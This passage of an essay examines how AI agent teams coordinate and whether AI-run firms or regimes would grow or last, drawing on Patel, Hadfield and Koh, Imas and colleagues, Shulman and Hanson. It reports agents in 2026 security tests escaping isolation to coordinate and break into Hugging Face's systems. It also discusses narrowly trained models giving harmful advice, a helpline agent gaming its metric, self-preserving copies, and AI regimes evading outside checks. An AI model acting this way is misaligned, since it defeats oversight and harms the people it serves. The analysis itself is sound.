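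The groups also differed in how they worked together. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but both completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

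A more capable model may also manage without a team. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 for the puzzle games partly because newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, now complete them easily. For those models, teamwork helps on harder tasks instead.

Until recently, most developers turned models into teams only by writing instructions for them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would start to train them for teamwork instead. Such training could make agents better at sharing information, and perhaps less likely to ignore problems outside their assignments. It would not resolve conflicts between users who want different things.

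Imas and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers who found that agents trained in groups easily fall into working independently, because that avoids having to divide up the work. Agents that keep to their own files rarely interfere with each other, but a firm made up of them would have little advantage over several separate firms.

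## Predictions about firms and regimes staffed by AI

Most published predictions about AI-run firms assume agents that work together better than the ones in these experiments. Some writers expect such agents to remove the obstacles to firms' growth, while others expect them to make markets so easy to use that firms have less reason to grow.

### A company of copied managers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest case for larger firms in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines AI that can do almost anything a person can. He thinks its greatest advantage would come from being software that a firm can copy, not from raw intelligence.

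Patel's main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees and relies on filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with AI copies of Pichai. The copies review every change to the company's code, answer customers and negotiate, all following one plan. A central version, "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. The copies exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing memos, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. He thinks it would be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone, because a single strategic insight could be worth billions.

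In the company Patel imagines, everyone works only for its profit, and organising work costs far less than it does today. He concludes that firms will probably become much larger, but he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Copying does not create a shared aim, though. If ten copies of a manager who wants his own division to grow each ran a different division, they would fight over the budget as hard as ten strangers. They would agree only if the original cared about something they have in common, such as Google's profit. Patel's firm therefore depends on how the original was trained, because the copies inherit its aims, whether good or bad.

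In a footnote, Patel suggests that even if AIs could communicate perfectly, a firm may want them to keep using short messages, because brevity forces them to work out what matters. But a short message leaves things out, and the sender may not know which details the receiver needs. A firm that followed this advice would bring back some of the miscommunication Patel expects to disappear.

He expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would suddenly know everything about the company while its shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". In a human firm, disagreements among the staff give shareholders some protection. An employee who thinks the chief executive is hiding losses may tell an auditor or a journalist. If every employee is a copy of the chief executive, they all have the same reasons to keep quiet. Shareholders therefore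 depend more on the staff having the right aims as the staff become more united.

### Profit as an outside test

If a firm can copy any worker it needs, it has less reason to buy from other firms. Patel asks whether the first fully automated company would therefore take over the whole economy, and doubts that this is inevitable. He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outside measure of success. Branwen compares this measure to the loss function used to train an AI, which scores how far the system is from the right answer. In a market, the measure is profits and losses. They arrive slowly, but a company cannot improve them just by changing its opinion of its plans.

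More computing makes such a test more important. Patel imagines mega-Sundar using its last five minutes of computing time to evaluate 1,000 strategies. Suppose all of them are worth nothing, and its estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten strategies would appear to be worth about 15 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 32. Evaluating more strategies would therefore make the firm more confident in a worthless plan, and it would discover the error only when customers didn't pay.

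Branwen also asks why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every industry. Companies consist of people, so a good one can't copy itself, and may not even preserve its own culture as it ages. An AI firm could copy itself, and Patel imagines giving 100 copies of Elon Musk $100 million each to start businesses in different industries. The owner could then expand the businesses that made money and close the rest, which would keep the outside test. But this test works only while customers can buy from somebody else, because once the copies have replaced all their competitors, a profit may show only that customers have no choice.

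Shareholders would also lose a way to judge a management they don't understand, because there would be no similar companies to compare a single giant firm's results with.

### An abrupt move to a few giants

The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh similarly write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the obstacles that stop human firms from growing without limit "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most also dislike work, so a firm has to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can at least try to give them rewards that leave them no reason to shirk.

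A firm's agents also produce data as they work, which the firm can use to improve all of them. Hadfield and Koh think this could make costs fall as a firm grows, which would favour the largest firms. They add that what an agent learns in one industry may be useful in others.

The change could be sudden. Hadfield and Koh draw on a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As keeping different capabilities in one organisation becomes cheaper and different markets begin to need the same ones, the model's economy switches abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

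For a simpler example, suppose there are 100 similar firms. A merger between any two would save 5 a year by sharing skills but add 5.1 to the cost of management, so no firms merge. If AI lowers that added cost to 4.9, every merger becomes worthwhile at once. The jump is so large because the firms are alike. If the added cost ranged from 2 to 12 depending on the merger, the same improvement would make only a few more mergers worthwhile.

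The claim that the obstacles are intrinsic to humans is too strong. Faster communication does not help when no agent yet knows whether customers will want a new product. Hadfield and Koh themselves note that when an agreement does not cover a situation, colleagues in human firms rely on shared norms and the value of a continuing relationship, which AI firms may lack. For example, colleagues might help another department now because they expect its help later. Hadfield and Koh ask how to build AI agents with a similar understanding of norms, and whether agents would need some form of money or record-keeping to trade such favours. Agents that fully shared the firm's goal would not need to be repaid, but they would still have to work out what a vague instruction meant.

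### Two firms of six coders

Imas and colleagues built a model that separates two kinds of ability. Competence is how well workers do their tasks. Coordination determines how well their productivity holds up as the firm grows, and covers communication, shared norms and conflicts of interest. In their main example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

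where L is the firm's competence and c is its average coordination score. The second term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the cost of having more colleagues to keep up with. As long as c is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the benefit.

The example starts with coders who are excellent at coding and poor at writing. The firm needs both skills, so its competence is only 1.8. The coders have a coordination score of 0.75. Each coder produces about 5.0 in a firm of six and about 4.8 in a firm of twelve, so twelve coders produce 59.5 in total if they are split into two equal firms and 57.2 if they work in one.

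The best number of workers is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. Doubling competence would double output but leave the best number of workers unchanged, because competence is not in the formula. When Imas and colleagues add six writers with the opposite strengths, output almost triples, but two mixed firms of six still do better than one firm of twelve, by 165.3 to 158.9. Adding two people who are bad at both tasks but have a coordination score of 0.97 raises the best size to seven.

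| Average coordination score | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.875 | 13 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The model does not show how much of the coders' shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from private aims. If half of it does, goal-aligned workers with the same skills would score 0.875. One firm of twelve would then produce 78.8 and two firms of six would produce 75.9, so removing the conflicts of interest would reverse the result. Even so, the best firm size would be only 13 workers. A firm could grow without limit only if its workers also overcame the coordination problems that remain when everyone shares the same goal.

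AI also changes the model because firms can run as many copies as they want at a fixed cost per copy, whereas skilled people are scarce. Imas and colleagues first consider AI that matches the average person in both kinds of ability. In that case, the best size for an AI firm is about seven copies. The number stays about the same when the AI is better than every human in both.

The big change comes when AI's coordination score rises above 1, so that each added copy makes the others more productive. In a market with practically unlimited demand, one giant AI firm then produces almost everything. Where demand is limited, human firms can survive beside it. Progress toward this threshold can also be self-reinforcing. If AI coordinates better than people do, a growing firm has more reason to replace people with AI, which raises the firm's average score and makes further growth worthwhile.

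A giant firm need not have many workers. As AI improves, fewer copies can supply the whole market, so the firm's headcount may fall.

The example fits the merger puzzle imperfectly because its formula treats everyone in a firm as one team. An owner who bought both firms of six could leave the coders in their separate teams and still get 59.5. Imas and colleagues deliberately leave out the internal structure of the firm, so below the threshold their model is better at explaining how large a team should be than how much one owner can own. Above the threshold, splitting the workers up reduces output, so the owner of a single large team has an advantage over separate firms.

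As Imas and colleagues say, whether AI will cross the threshold is an open question. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over in practice.

They also report that agents coordinated well on something nobody wanted during security tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared store of software into a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them. Of these agents, 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A high coordination score is therefore valuable to a firm only if the agents pursue the firm's goal.

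### When AI makes markets cheaper

AI may also make it easier for firms to do business with each other. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that transaction costs come from work AI agents could do very cheaply. An agent has no better use for its time, so it could start looking for a summer rental eighteen months ahead and bargain with many owners at once.

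Shahidi and colleagues expect large changes in what firms make for themselves and what they buy. They do not predict that firms will shrink, and they leave superintelligent AI out of their analysis.

Lower transaction costs can also create new problems. If applying for a job takes an AI agent almost no effort, 200 people who used to send five applications each might send 100 each. Employers would then receive 20,000 applications instead of 1,000 for the same number of jobs. Charging for each application would reduce the number, but it would bring back some of the cost of using the market. Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to find new ways to make prices hard to compare, and warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform.

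In *The Headless Firm*, Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek predict smaller firms only in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine, law and software. A customer would describe a job to one AI system, and each part of the job would go through a shared technical standard to a specialised agent from an outside supplier. In fields with more stable knowledge, such as manufacturing and logistics, they expect AI to make firms larger by reducing control loss.

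Their main reason is the cost of keeping agents up to date. If keeping a legal research agent current costs 100 a year, a specialist with 50 clients needs to charge each of them only 2, while a company that builds its own agent pays the full 100. But Williamson's reply about economies of scale applies here too, since the company could buy the specialist and have it keep serving the other 49 clients.

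Klein and Wieczorek also argue that a market replaces bad suppliers quickly, while office politics and career worries protect bad teams inside a firm. Goal-aligned AI workers would remove most of that difference. Klein and Wieczorek further argue that independent specialists can update their systems whenever they like, whereas a firm with tightly connected systems has to test every change against the rest. This argument would still apply to a firm with goal-aligned AI workers.

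The same problem limits the market Klein and Wieczorek describe. It works well when a customer can check each supplier's work separately. But if the pieces also have to agree with one another, the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of suppliers, just as communication paths grow much faster than the number of divisions. They therefore expect systems such as bank ledgers, where every entry has to be consistent, to stay integrated.

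Central control could remain strong even if firms became smaller. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few enormous companies to coordinate the small specialists, and think one coordinator could in theory manage millions of agents. If that coordinator also controlled the suppliers' identities, reputations or prices, it could become a gatekeeper for the whole market, and thousands of legally independent firms might then depend on it even though it owned none of them.

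Nobody has tested their model on data about real firms, and both authors founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. Their general point, which Coase made about the telephone, does not depend on their model.

Even if market transaction costs are low, a single firm should still have the advantage that its AI workers can share everything they know, while agents from competing companies have secrets to protect. This matters most for work that combines sensitive information from many places, such as designing a new chip, and very little for simple purchases such as office chairs.

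### From a large firm to a lasting regime

These predictions are about how large a firm can grow while it has competitors, so they do not settle whether an AI-run regime governing a whole society would last.

Emulations are programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He warns that their abilities and internal coordination could increase the risk that they override human values. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

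Suppose two groups of copies run on rented computers. In the first, each copy accepts deletion when its job is finished. In the second, copies insist on being kept running, which uses up money the group could have invested. If the groups start equal and the first grows by 10% a year while the second grows by 9%, the first will be 58% larger after fifty years. If they compete for the same computers, the second may not last that long.

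This argument explains why a united group might defeat its rivals, but not why it would stay united afterwards, since the competition that rewarded self-sacrifice ends with the last rival. Copying inside the group continues. Suppose one copy in a million tends to get itself duplicated slightly more often, so that it leaves 1% more descendants than the others in each round of copying. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds, which is less than four years at one round a day. The regime would have to look for such changes and remove them, even with no outside enemy forcing it to.

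The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman's paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He treated it as an additional argument for a view he associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind with well-integrated values will soon rule the world. One of his doubts was whether anyone can easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. If not, a copy's values may also change when it learns a new job.

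Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment that illustrates this worry. Researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws, and this narrow training also changed how the model behaved on unrelated subjects. It gave terrible advice, and suggested that a user with marriage problems try hiring an assassin.

### Why inefficiency need not cause a break-up

The limits on a firm's growth stop it from expanding but don't break it up. A firm that has reached Coase's limit would lose money on its next purchase but may be earning a good profit on everything it already owns.

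Large firms break up only when somebody acts, for example when shareholders sell a division, key employees leave, or creditors force the company to close. Often they act because a competitor is doing better. An AI-run regime with no rivals and a loyal workforce might face none of these pressures.

Suppose a regime produces 90 units from resources that independent organisations could use to produce 100, and needs 60 of its units to maintain itself. Competitors that produced 100 from the same resources could gradually take its customers and materials. Without competitors, it has 30 units to spare and can remain inefficient indefinitely. A regime can therefore be much larger than the most profitable firm and still last.

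But without competitors, the regime may never learn that 100 was possible. It has no outside prices to guide it, which was Mises's objection to socialist planning, and no foreign country whose methods it can copy. If unnoticed mistakes reduced its output by 1% a year and nothing offset them, output would fall from 90 to below 60 after 41 years. Even then, the regime might become smaller and poorer without breaking up, because a break-up would require some part of it to have both a reason to leave and the means to do so.

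The regime could compare methods by letting regions use different ones and publishing the results. As with a firm's internal experiments, the centre would have to tolerate methods it considered mistaken. It could also leave private firms and markets in place, and keep only the final authority over them. It would then have real prices, but the people who ran those firms would have to believe its promise not to take their profits whenever that seemed useful. Loyal AI staff would not make that promise more believable, or stop people outside the staff from lobbying.

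### How the human costs could return

An AI workforce could also develop competing aims, most easily if the firm gives each unit a separate target. Patel suggests that a large AI firm might run something like evolution among its departments, giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. Hadfield and Koh observe that developers typically train AI agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers they serve.

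An AI agent on a helpline might waste the firm's time even though it has no salary or career to protect. Suppose the agent can either solve a customer's problem in 20 minutes or take 5 minutes to refer him to another department, which then needs 25. Referring him uses 10 more minutes of the firm's time, but it lets the agent serve twelve customers an hour instead of three. An agent trained to serve as many customers as possible will therefore refer them all.

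Evolution among departments would make this worse. If the firm copied whichever agents had the best figures, it would fill the helpline with agents that passed problems on to the other department. That department would look slow by comparison and might lose its computing budget, even though it was the only one helping customers.

Gradual drift between copies can have the same effect even if no one sets a bad target. In the contest model of lobbying, each of two division heads spends a quarter of what it would gain by winning. Suppose their projects are equally good and each would earn 100. If each head has come to value its own division's earnings 10% more than the other's, it gains 10 by winning and so spends 2.5. Together they waste 5, a tenth of the 50 that human heads would waste if each cared only about their own division.

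Suspicion may reduce a firm's output more than the drift itself. Suppose one worker in 100 has drifted and will destroy as much as five workers produce, but nobody can tell which one. If each inspection takes 2% of a worker's output, inspecting everyone takes the output of two workers and prevents the loss of five workers' output. The firm should therefore inspect everyone, which means it has an audit department again even though 99 of its workers are loyal.

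Drift could break up a regime as well as limit its growth. If a regime trains a separate model for each region, the copies in one region may all drift in the same direction. They would then share an aim that the centre did not, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do. They might already agree on seeking independence, whereas a human governor who wants it has to find out secretly who will support him.

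Replacing every worker once a month with a fresh copy of a trusted original would prevent drift from building up. But the firm would lose whatever the workers had learned that month. Patel proposes having a central AI absorb the lessons and pass them to new copies. If Hanson is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, the central AI might absorb some of the drift as well.

Copies of an AI already tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out across a firm or an economy, and compare the danger to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A change in the central AI's goals would spread in the same way. The inspectors would be copies too, unless the firm kept some workers of a different origin to check the rest.
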